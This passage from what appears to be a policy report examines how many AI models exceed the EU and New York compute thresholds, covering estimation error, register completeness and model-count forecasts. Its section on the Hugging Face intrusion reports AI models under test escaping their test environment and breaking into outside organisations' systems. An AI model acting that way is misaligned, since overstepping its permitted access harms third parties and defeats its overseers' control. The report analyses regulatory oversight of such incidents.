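| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
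| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven were too high. The two models closest to the EU's threshold from below, at 6.3 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, were both estimated to be above it, so an official who relied on the method would have pursued two developers that had no duty to notify. It is harder to judge how often the method would miss a model above the threshold, because the only such model in the test used almost four times the threshold amount, and none was close to it at, say, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

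The method has also become less reliable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after the long initial run, using techniques that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut the compute for the initial run about tenfold and keep the same performance. A curve fitted to older models might therefore give an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a reasoning model that needed only 5 × 10^24.

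Epoch AI knew of the problem, so it did not use test scores to estimate compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. That left it with little to base those estimates on except the developer's resources and the likely size of the underlying model.

### A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose outsiders estimate from test scores that a closed model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 20% below the EU's threshold. If the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is either 3.6 × 10^24 or 1.8 × 10^25. If it is the higher figure, the developer should have notified the European Commission.

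Epoch AI also gives each record in its main database a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval. The table applies each label to the same estimate.

| Size of the error | Lowest true value (FLOP) | Highest true value (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2.2, the average for test scores | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 3, "Confident" | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 5, the upper end for test scores | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
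| Factor of 10, "Likely" | 8.0 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 31, "Speculative" | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

Every row includes the EU's threshold, even the row for records in the best category. The last row also includes the American states' threshold of 10^26.

The chance that the model is really above 10^25 is roughly 39%, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, are as likely to be high as low, and exceed a factor of five in one case out of 20. I would treat that as an upper estimate if the test is any guide, because most of its estimates were too high.

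The Commission asks developers to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer knows far better than any outsider where its model stands relative to the 10^25 threshold. An outside estimate based on test scores can be five times too high, so it would need to be around 5 × 10^25 to show that a developer should have filed. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25, so test scores alone would not show that either model had reached the threshold.

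Training cost can help check an estimate based on test scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, $30 million would buy about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, close to the estimate from test scores. Both methods are weak, but their agreement makes the estimate more convincing. An official would still want the developer's own figure.

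An accurate outside estimate of the compute used to train the model itself could still fall below the legal total, because the Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

### Thirty-three models and 22 doubtful ones

Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025 and contains 33 publicly disclosed models that Epoch believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch labels nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure, only an argument that the model must be above the threshold.

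Twelve of the other 25 models have estimates close to the threshold, between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25, and eight of those estimates are low-precision. If low-precision estimates are typically off by a factor of about two, several of these models could be below the threshold.

Whether a model is counted can depend heavily on judgement, as it did for Inflection-2.5. Its developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25. That would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. But the developer had reported 10^25 for the earlier Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of tests. Epoch therefore assumed that it had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and included it. That assumption is reasonable, but better training methods could also explain the improvement.

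The case for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has a similar weakness. Epoch AI included it because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by the time of its release. But Epoch's own analysis of GPT-5 makes better performance a weak reason to infer more compute. GPT-4.1 may well be above 10^25 anyway, since GPT-4.5 used an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 and a successor could have used far less and still passed the threshold.

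The group lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. If all 22 were above it and every entry on the main list were correct, the total would be 55. It could also be lower than 33.

Epoch AI had no standard tests for image and video models, so it compared them by how much people liked their output. Meta had reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP for its video model, Movie Gen. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 made better videos, and the companies had ample hardware, so Epoch AI put both models on the list. The Chinese video models Kling and Seedance are among the 22 doubtful cases. No image model made the list, partly because some of the best came from developers that probably couldn't afford a run of that size.

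The search also covered audio, biology and game-playing models, and found none publicly disclosed above 10^25. A register with the EU's threshold would therefore have had no biological models to list, even with perfect compliance and no exemption for narrow tools.

The group also keeps its count down by counting a model and its later variants once, so the many adapted versions of Llama 3.1 405B add nothing to the total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) likewise treats DeepSeek-R1 and V3 as a single model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. The paper acknowledges that some variants may be significant in their own right.

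### The database in November 2026

Epoch AI's database is current. *Downloads* shows that the group updated its data files between November 16 and 24, 2026. *Records*, Epoch AI's field-by-field description of the database, counts 3,731 models, of which 521 were or may have been trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. It gives no total for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

Totals from secondary sources conflict. Tech Jack Solutions attributes two counts of models above 10^25 to Epoch AI, 12 on April 20, 2026, and more than 30 in May. It doesn't know whether new releases or a recount explains the jump. The 12 can't be a full count if the earlier list was right, because that list already had 33 models in mid-2025. The same page says frontier training compute grows 44-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI uses 4.6-fold in its projections, so the 44 may be missing a decimal point. The best first-hand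 count is still the mid-2025 list, with 33 models and 22 doubtful ones. The true number must have risen since, because a model that has passed a fixed threshold stays above it.

According to Epoch AI, training compute is on record for 1,429 of the 3,731 models, or 38%. The number of parameters is available for 64%, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%. The 38% figure overstates the gap for threshold-based tracking, because the database goes back to 1950 and many of the models without a compute figure are too small or too old to be near a threshold.

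*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected systems, with compute figures drawn mainly from Epoch AI's data. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the proportions don't carry over to all models, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a problem for compute thresholds because the largest developers mostly keep their best models closed, so outsiders know least about the models the thresholds were meant to cover.

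Outsiders know most about open-weight models, whose training compute they can calculate if the developer says how much text each model was trained on.

Coverage also varies by field. As of June 2026, the database held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onward, and Epoch AI considers its coverage of these the most thorough. It says coverage of more specialised domains, such as audio generation, is probably worse, but doesn't say by how much. A specialist model's absence from the database is therefore weaker evidence that it doesn't exist than a chatbot's absence would be.

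Smaller general models are easier to miss too. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train (or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, if that is higher), has over a million monthly users, advanced the state of the art or has comparable historical importance. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI considered only 156 of them notable. Where a developer trains one design in several sizes, Epoch AI favours the version that used the most compute, so the smaller versions may not have entries of their own.

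The number of known models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP has grown quickly. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 confirmed models and 86 possible ones, or 167 in all. The comparable figure in November 2026 was 521. Some of that growth comes from better searching rather than new models, but the totals don't show how much.

### Estimating what both lists miss

Suppose an official register contains 20 models above 10^25 FLOP, a research group's list contains 33, and 16 models appear on both. These numbers are invented, though Epoch AI's list also has 33 models. Together the two hypothetical lists contain 20 + 33 − 16 = 37 different models, but the number of models on neither list is unknown.

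Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. The share of marked animals in the second group indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

In the invented case, the researchers found 16 of the 20 models on the official register, or 80%. If they are just as good at finding models that the register lacks, their 33 entries are 80% of everything there is:

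N = list A × list B / overlap = 20 × 33 / 16 ≈ 41

About four models are therefore on neither list. The official register covers 20 of an estimated 41 models, a little under half. A simple comparison with the researchers' list gives a similar share, 16 of 33. The estimated total is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It would be 47 with 14 shared models instead of 16, and 37 with 18.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a model more or less likely to be on the other. Epidemiologists use the same method to check disease registers, and they often find this assumption doubtful. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of notifications in the Belgian region of Wallonia in 2012, compared the official list with one from microbiologists. But the microbiologists were legally required to notify cases, so a case on their list was more likely to be on the official one. This kind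 of link makes the overlap too large, so the estimated total is too low and the register looks more complete than it is.

Registers of AI models are likely to have the same problem. A well-publicised launch draws researchers' attention to a model and makes it risky for the developer not to file. If officials use the researchers' list to look for developers that haven't filed, models on that list become even more likely to appear on the register.

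Suppose that the 41 models in the example are only the ones their developers announced, and that another 19 exist which nobody outside their companies knows about. Neither list contains any of the 19, so the three numbers in the formula don't change and the estimate is still 41. But the true total is 60, and the register covers only 33% of it. Matching the two lists more carefully would not help, because the method can only estimate the number of models that had some chance of appearing on each list.

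The bias can also make the estimated total too high. A secretive developer might give the Commission an exact compute figure and tell the public nothing, so researchers would leave its model among the doubtful cases and the overlap would be too small. I think this is the lesser problem at present, because researchers tend to include the best-known closed models even without a figure, though I cannot be sure they do the same for obscure ones.

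Errors in the compute estimates can also distort the estimated total. If five of the 17 models that only the researchers list are really below 10^25, removing them lowers the total by six, to 20 × 28 / 16 = 35. The two lists must also cover the same period and agree on what counts as one model. A list that ends in mid-2025 would be a poor match for an official one from late 2026, such as the list that the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish.

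Two lists alone are not enough to determine whether they are independent. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares estimates of workplace deaths in Norway with four registers, notes that the independence assumption can't be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a third makes it possible to assess the link between the other two. That review found only one study that had used three.

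Which sources are used to check a list for missing models matters as much as how many. Rahman and colleagues found many models that were new to them by searching Baidu. When they searched the academic literature, every large model they found was already on their list. Treated as a second list, the academic search would imply that nothing was missing. It drew on much the same publicity as the leaderboards and company announcements, whereas the Baidu search reached developers missing from English-language sources.

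A third list would help count unannounced models only if it drew on something other than publicity. One possibility is a list of organisations with enough chips to train a model above the threshold. Rahman and colleagues thought identifying these organisations would be worthwhile, but left it outside their search. Such a list couldn't go straight into the formula because it would name organisations, not models, but officials could use it to decide whom to ask.

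## What enforcement records and incidents show about missing entries

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires, or to have said how many models developers have notified, so nobody outside the Commission can yet compare its register with an independent count. The Commission's August 3 notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), announces a list of more than 180 signatories to a code on labelling AI-generated content but mentions no list of models. Another Commission page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, explains the duty to notify and says that the AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025, but gives no number. A list could exist without appearing on either page, but the enforcement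 notice would probably have mentioned a first official list.

Even a published list would be hard to check at first. According to the European Commission, developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, at about the time the duty to notify began. An official list published before the 2027 deadline could therefore omit all 33 without any developer being late. A fair comparison needs an independent count of models released in the EU since August 2025.

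The list would also need to show how each model got onto it. Under Article 52, the European Commission can designate a systemic-risk model that it discovers on its own, so a model's presence on the list doesn't prove that the developer filed anything.

The Commission's means of discovering such models are fairly new. By early August 2026 it had opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. The 60-member scientific panel that can alert it to dangerous models below the threshold had only recently held its first meeting, so it is unlikely to have raised many alerts in the first year of the duty to notify. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that just over 40 people worked in the AI Office's safety unit. The office gained another 38 staff around the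 start of enforcement, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

### The first information requests

The Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first requests for information about three weeks later. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on August 26 that the requests had gone out that week. Mondaq's date of August 29 must be wrong, because Euractiv's article had already appeared. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, published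 that weekend.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send these questions to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. The Commission sent a separate set of questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

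Some reports merge the two. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story, says that more than 30 companies were questioned, mostly about safety and copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also gives a single total, for companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Either report alone could suggest that the Commission asked 30 developers about safety, but according to Euractiv's more detailed account, a smaller group received the safety questions.

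The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen said OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

Sources also differ on how the Commission chose the companies for the copyright questions. Euractiv reports that the recipients had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or ignored informal questions about copyright. Mondaq says they had done both. If Euractiv is right, some of the 30 may have published a summary.

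The requests are evidence that dozens of companies were behind on transparency a year after the duty began, but they do not show how many systemic-risk models are missing from the Commission's records. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies with models above 10^25 FLOP at five to 15 worldwide. If that is still about right, at least half of the recipients had no model to notify the Commission about.

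A company can also meet one duty and not the other. Suppose 12 companies have to notify the Commission, ten do so, and all 12 publish their summaries. None would receive a copyright request for lack of a summary, but two notifications would still be missing. A company might also send the Commission a compute figure in confidence and publish nothing about its data. None of the public accounts mentions a question about models that a developer had failed to notify.

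### Missing training-data summaries

Because the summaries are public, outsiders can count them, which they can't do with notifications. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, did so in the week enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries and about 20 models that should have had one and did not, leaving out those that have until 2027 to comply. That is a coverage of roughly 66%:

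39 / (39 + 20) ≈ 0.66

The figure could be too low or too high. Google published one document for a whole family of models, so the 39 summaries cover more than 39 models. Some of the 20 missing summaries may also exist, because the researchers found several others only by accident, on pages far from the model's other documentation. But the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies. If each lacked at least one summary, as Mondaq's account implies, then at least 31 were missing and coverage falls to 39 out of 70, or 56%. The researchers probably didn't know about some of the smaller companies on the Commission's list.

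Compliance was much worse earlier on. In March 2026, an official said smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the summaries (Bertuzzi, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes a check that found nothing from OpenAI, Google or xAI. By August all three had published something. The prospect of fines is the obvious explanation, though the companies also had more time to prepare. If notifications follow the same pattern, the Commission's records may be less complete for the first year than for the second.

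The shortfall was uneven. AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, although all had recently released models. Several of these companies publish open-weight models that anyone in Europe can download, and the Commission counts a download as a way of placing a model on the market. A developer that ignores its duty to publish a summary may well ignore its duty to notify the Commission confidentially, so if any notifications are missing, they seem most likely to be from these developers.

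Published summaries can also be uninformative. The researchers graded 38 of them, which averaged about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Sol was different enough to need its own.

Developers may be more likely to notify the Commission than to publish a training-data summary. Notification takes little more than a compute figure and an explanation, which the public never sees, whereas a detailed account of training data could help copyright holders sue. The companies involved are also few and mostly well known. But a missing summary can embarrass a developer on the day it releases a model, while only the Commission can notice a missing notification, and only if it knows about the training run.

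### Earlier AI disclosure duties

An older disclosure law, in force in New York City since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited every year for race and sex bias and to post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices to job applicants from 13 (3.3%).

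Those percentages aren't compliance rates, because the law covers a tool only if it largely replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that its tool isn't covered. An outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues called this result "null compliance".

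The city's own checks did little to identify non-compliance. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's office re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The companies and the law were the same in both reviews, so most of the difference must come from how hard the reviewers looked and how they read the rules.

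Since December 2020, an executive order has required American federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five had supplied complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories, and some had listed things that they later decided were not AI.

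In the UK, central government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024. By January 2025 the government's website had 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. That was clearly few for the whole of central government, but there was no reliable count of the tools that needed a record, so nobody could calculate what share of the required records had been published.

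The 4.6% figure from New York City is very weak evidence about frontier registries. That law applies to many employers, most of which have never attracted a regulator's attention, while only a few companies train models above 10^25 FLOP. A compute total is also much less open to interpretation than "substantially assist". The record of the federal and British duties is a poor guide to companies that could lose 3% of their turnover, because those duties fell on public bodies that faced no fines.

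The problem of self-classification does carry over, at least near the threshold. A developer that calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its model may have left out private synthetic data by mistake, taken advantage of the 30% margin, or counted everything correctly. In each case the Commission receives no notification, and it can tell the cases apart only by asking for the calculation, which requires knowing whom to ask. The Comptroller's audit suggests that a regulator that looks only briefly will find few violations and may take that as a sign of good compliance.

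### Models before release

Everything so far concerns publicly available models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. MLex (2026) explains that a separate exemption covers research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Yet a developer may have to notify the Commission before the main training run begins.

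The European Commission reconciles these rules by tying notification to models "to be placed on the EU market", so the duty to notify depends on the developer's plans. Suppose two companies start identical training runs of 10^26 FLOP on the same day. The first intends to sell access in Europe in the autumn, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The second wants the model only for its own research, so on this reading it owes no notice unless its plans change, even though the two models are equally capable and neither has been released yet.

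A company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. This presumably includes a model that handles a company's insurance claims, but not one that only designs experiments for the company's next model. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial product is harder to classify, and AI companies commonly use their strongest models this way.

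A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had the wrong plan. If the second company decides in October to release its model after all, a notice filed that month looks on time, even if the model has been running internally since June.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The case shows who learns what, and in what order, when an AI system causes harm before or around its release. The table draws on The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), a Reuters report relayed by Financial Express, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also includes the date of the first information requests.

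| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| By July 16 | Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public | An autonomous AI agent had broken in; nobody outside knew whose it was |
| Before July 21 | European Commission | OpenAI told it privately about the incident |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| Late July | European Commission, then the public | Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests |
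| From August 24 | European Commission | Companies began to receive its first formal requests, on security and monitoring among other things |
| November 6 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents occurred in Europe |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and published an account five days before OpenAI publicly identified who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to the German broadcaster DW. A public register might have helped a little then by giving investigators a short list of companies to call, but a compute figure could not have linked the intrusion to a particular model.

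OpenAI told the Commission about the intrusion before telling the public, but the intrusion had already happened. The Commission would still have been told only afterward if both models had been on its list with accurate entries.

On November 6, 108 days after OpenAI's public statement, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. Virkkunen said that companies had sent incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Filing rules can't fix that, because a developer can't report an event it hasn't noticed.

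It is also unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because of the exemption for testing before release. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* instead treats one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a product on sale in Europe, with all the duties of a released model. MLex describes the models as unreleased. Part of the disagreement may be about timing, since DW reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that same month, and the model may have been unreleased at the time of the intrusion but on sale by the time lawyers discussed it.

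For any model that was already on the European market, DIGITAL SME has the better argument, because a developer's duty to report serious incidents is hard to reconcile with an exception for accidents during its own further tests. For an unreleased model, the answer seems to depend on what "real-world" testing means. OpenAI meant to run a contained test, which the exemption covers, but the model then acted on a real company's systems, which the drafters do not seem to have had in mind. According to MLex, lawmakers and legal experts have begun to ask whether the Act needs an update.

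The dispute was still open in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. Both articles said that the EU was investigating the two companies. In November, Virkkunen was more cautious, describing requests for information as the usual first step and a formal investigation as a possible next one.

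The Commission learned of the incidents anyway. Officials said in July that both companies had told it about them before going public, and the Financial Express report calls these briefings voluntary. By November, Virkkunen was describing incident reporting as an obligation that the companies had met. Both descriptions fit what happened, but only under the second would a developer that preferred to keep quiet have to report an incident.

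American officials had been involved with GPT-5.6 before its launch, which OpenAI delayed at the government's request, according to DW. In June, President Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release. Such reviews don't necessarily protect outsiders while a developer is still testing a model, and the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test.

### European access to Claude Mythos Preview

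Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was publicly known, but authorities had difficulty examining it. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology partners and security companies because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model directly, although it has no statute comparable to the EU's AI Act behind it.

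It isn't certain that the Commission had asked, and its spokesman didn't answer when a journalist put the question to him. OpenAI had meanwhile voluntarily offered the Commission access to its security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Pisonero Hernández reports that by June Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos.

Registration would have made little difference here, because European officials already knew the model's name, its developer and roughly why people were worried about it. They lacked first-hand evidence of what it could do, and warning time starts when officials get that evidence. For at least several weeks, the British authorities had it while the Commission had only what Anthropic chose to tell it.

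The case is also partly out of date. The Commission could not compel anyone in May, but since August 2 it has been able to request access to a model for evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. A long wait is therefore less likely for a model on the EU market. Access is much less certain for a model that its developer offers only to partners outside the EU, or to nobody.

### New York's summaries of internal use

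New York's law, by contrast, can cover an unreleased model from the day its training starts, because its definition of a frontier model does not depend on whether the model is on the market. New York also receives quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, whereas the European notice is submitted once and gives a compute figure.

The summaries can still arrive late. If a company starts using a new model internally on January 10 and sends its first summary on March 31, the state learns about the risk after 80 days of use. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could begin and end in that time. The separate duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours would probably not cover such an intrusion. The one at Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries and fell far short of a catastrophe, so it would not obviously meet the law's definition of a critical incident.

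The summaries also depend on the developer's own assessment, so they will omit any risk the company has not noticed. Only large frontier developers have to send them. A laboratory that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the state's threshold, and keeps it in-house does not have to report anything to New York. If it has no plans for the European market, it probably does not have to report anything to the Commission either.

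## Forecasts of how many models will cross fixed thresholds

Developers keep training larger models, so a register with a fixed compute threshold will keep growing. In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and Epoch AI forecast more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030.

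### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning begin with all the computation that AI developers use, whether for training or anything else, and estimate how fast it will grow. They had two growth rates to choose from. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A forecast by Romeo Dean, which adds up trends in chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips that do AI work, implied only 3.4-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other:

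0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

Next, they assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments, running models for users, and other work.

Kumar and Manning then express the size of each year's largest training run as a share of all that year's training compute. GPT-3 used 46% of the 2020 total, while the largest model of 2022 used 15%. In their forecast, they let the share vary between 5% and 50% and give lower values more weight, because they expect more companies to compete at the frontier.

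The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models ten times as large together received roughly ten times as much compute. Models within a factor of ten of the largest therefore get about 90% of the compute, the next tenfold band gets 9%, and the one below that gets 0.9%. A program draws models at random from each band until it has used up the band's compute, then counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran the program 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

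Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP on released models in a year, and the largest model uses 20% of it, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The top band then runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and accounts for 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total. A typical model in the middle of that band uses about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the band holds about 14 models. The next band down has a tenth of the compute, but its models each use a tenth as much, so it also holds about 14.

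The number of models in a band therefore depends on the largest model's share, not on total spending. A 5% share would give 57 models per band, and a 50% share about six. Higher spending moves the bands up, so more of them lie above 10^25. At 4.1-fold annual growth, they move up by about 0.6 of a band a year, so each year brings eight or nine more new models above 10^25 than the year before. The medians follow this pattern, with 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

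The table gives Kumar and Manning's medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three columns of figures are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 by year's end | Above 10^26 by year's end | Above 10^27 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
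| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column shows how many models a threshold set relative to the largest model would catch. The method nearly guarantees that this number stays stable, because the number of models near the top depends on the largest model's share, and the forecast draws that share from the same range every year. The real number varied more, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

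### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI first estimates the compute of the largest training run by multiplying hardware spending by performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then takes the historical distribution of model sizes relative to the largest and adjusts it for the number of models expected near the top. Finally, it samples as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to release.

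| Scenario for 2030 | Hardware for the largest run | Notable models a year | Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | Total above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The group first assumed $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, but lowered both after calculating how much electricity all the models would need. Even the reduced aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training, while Epoch AI expects all AI data centres together to have around 100 gigawatts by 2030. It calls that scenario plausible but unlikely, and given the electricity required, the scenario seems more unlikely than plausible.

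The two forecasts start close and then diverge. For the start of 2026, Epoch AI projected 10 models above 10^26 and Kumar and Manning projected seven. The figures are about 30 and 24 a year later, and 80 and 47 by the start of 2028. Part of the difference probably comes from Kumar and Manning's assumption that a smaller share of compute goes to training from 2027. The early agreement is only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since both rely on the same database.

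### What drives the range

Kumar and Manning reran their forecast with different assumptions, which moved the medians for the end of 2028 a long way.

| Assumption changed | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 81 |
| Every share from 5% to 50% is equally likely for the largest model | 137 | 68 |
| The faster, historical growth rate gets a tenth of the weight | 150 | 64 |
| The historical growth rate gets half the weight | 195 | 101 |
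| Training takes 70% to 90% of all compute | 221 | 105 |
| Smaller models receive much more of the training compute | 359 | 113 |

The last change matters most for the EU's threshold. Kumar and Manning made it because the database includes only notable models and so misses many smaller ones. The median forecast is for 27 models above 10^27 by 2028, so a model just above 10^25 would be at least a hundred times smaller than the largest and may attract little notice. With the extra small models, the 90% interval for the number above 10^25 is 205 to 637. The count could therefore exceed the headline figure of 306, because the original interval covers uncertainty about spending and market structure but not about models missing from the data.

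Epoch AI found a similar shift over time. Its projection for 2025, when 10^26 FLOP was the frontier, depended heavily on how many developers were working near the frontier. The number of such developers hardly affects the projection for 2030, because 10^26 FLOP will be ordinary by then. The total number of models and the spread of their sizes matter more. Using the spread from 2017 instead of the one from 2010 can change the projected count by a factor of two. Hardware efficiency and the length of training runs make little difference.

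### The forecasts against actual counts

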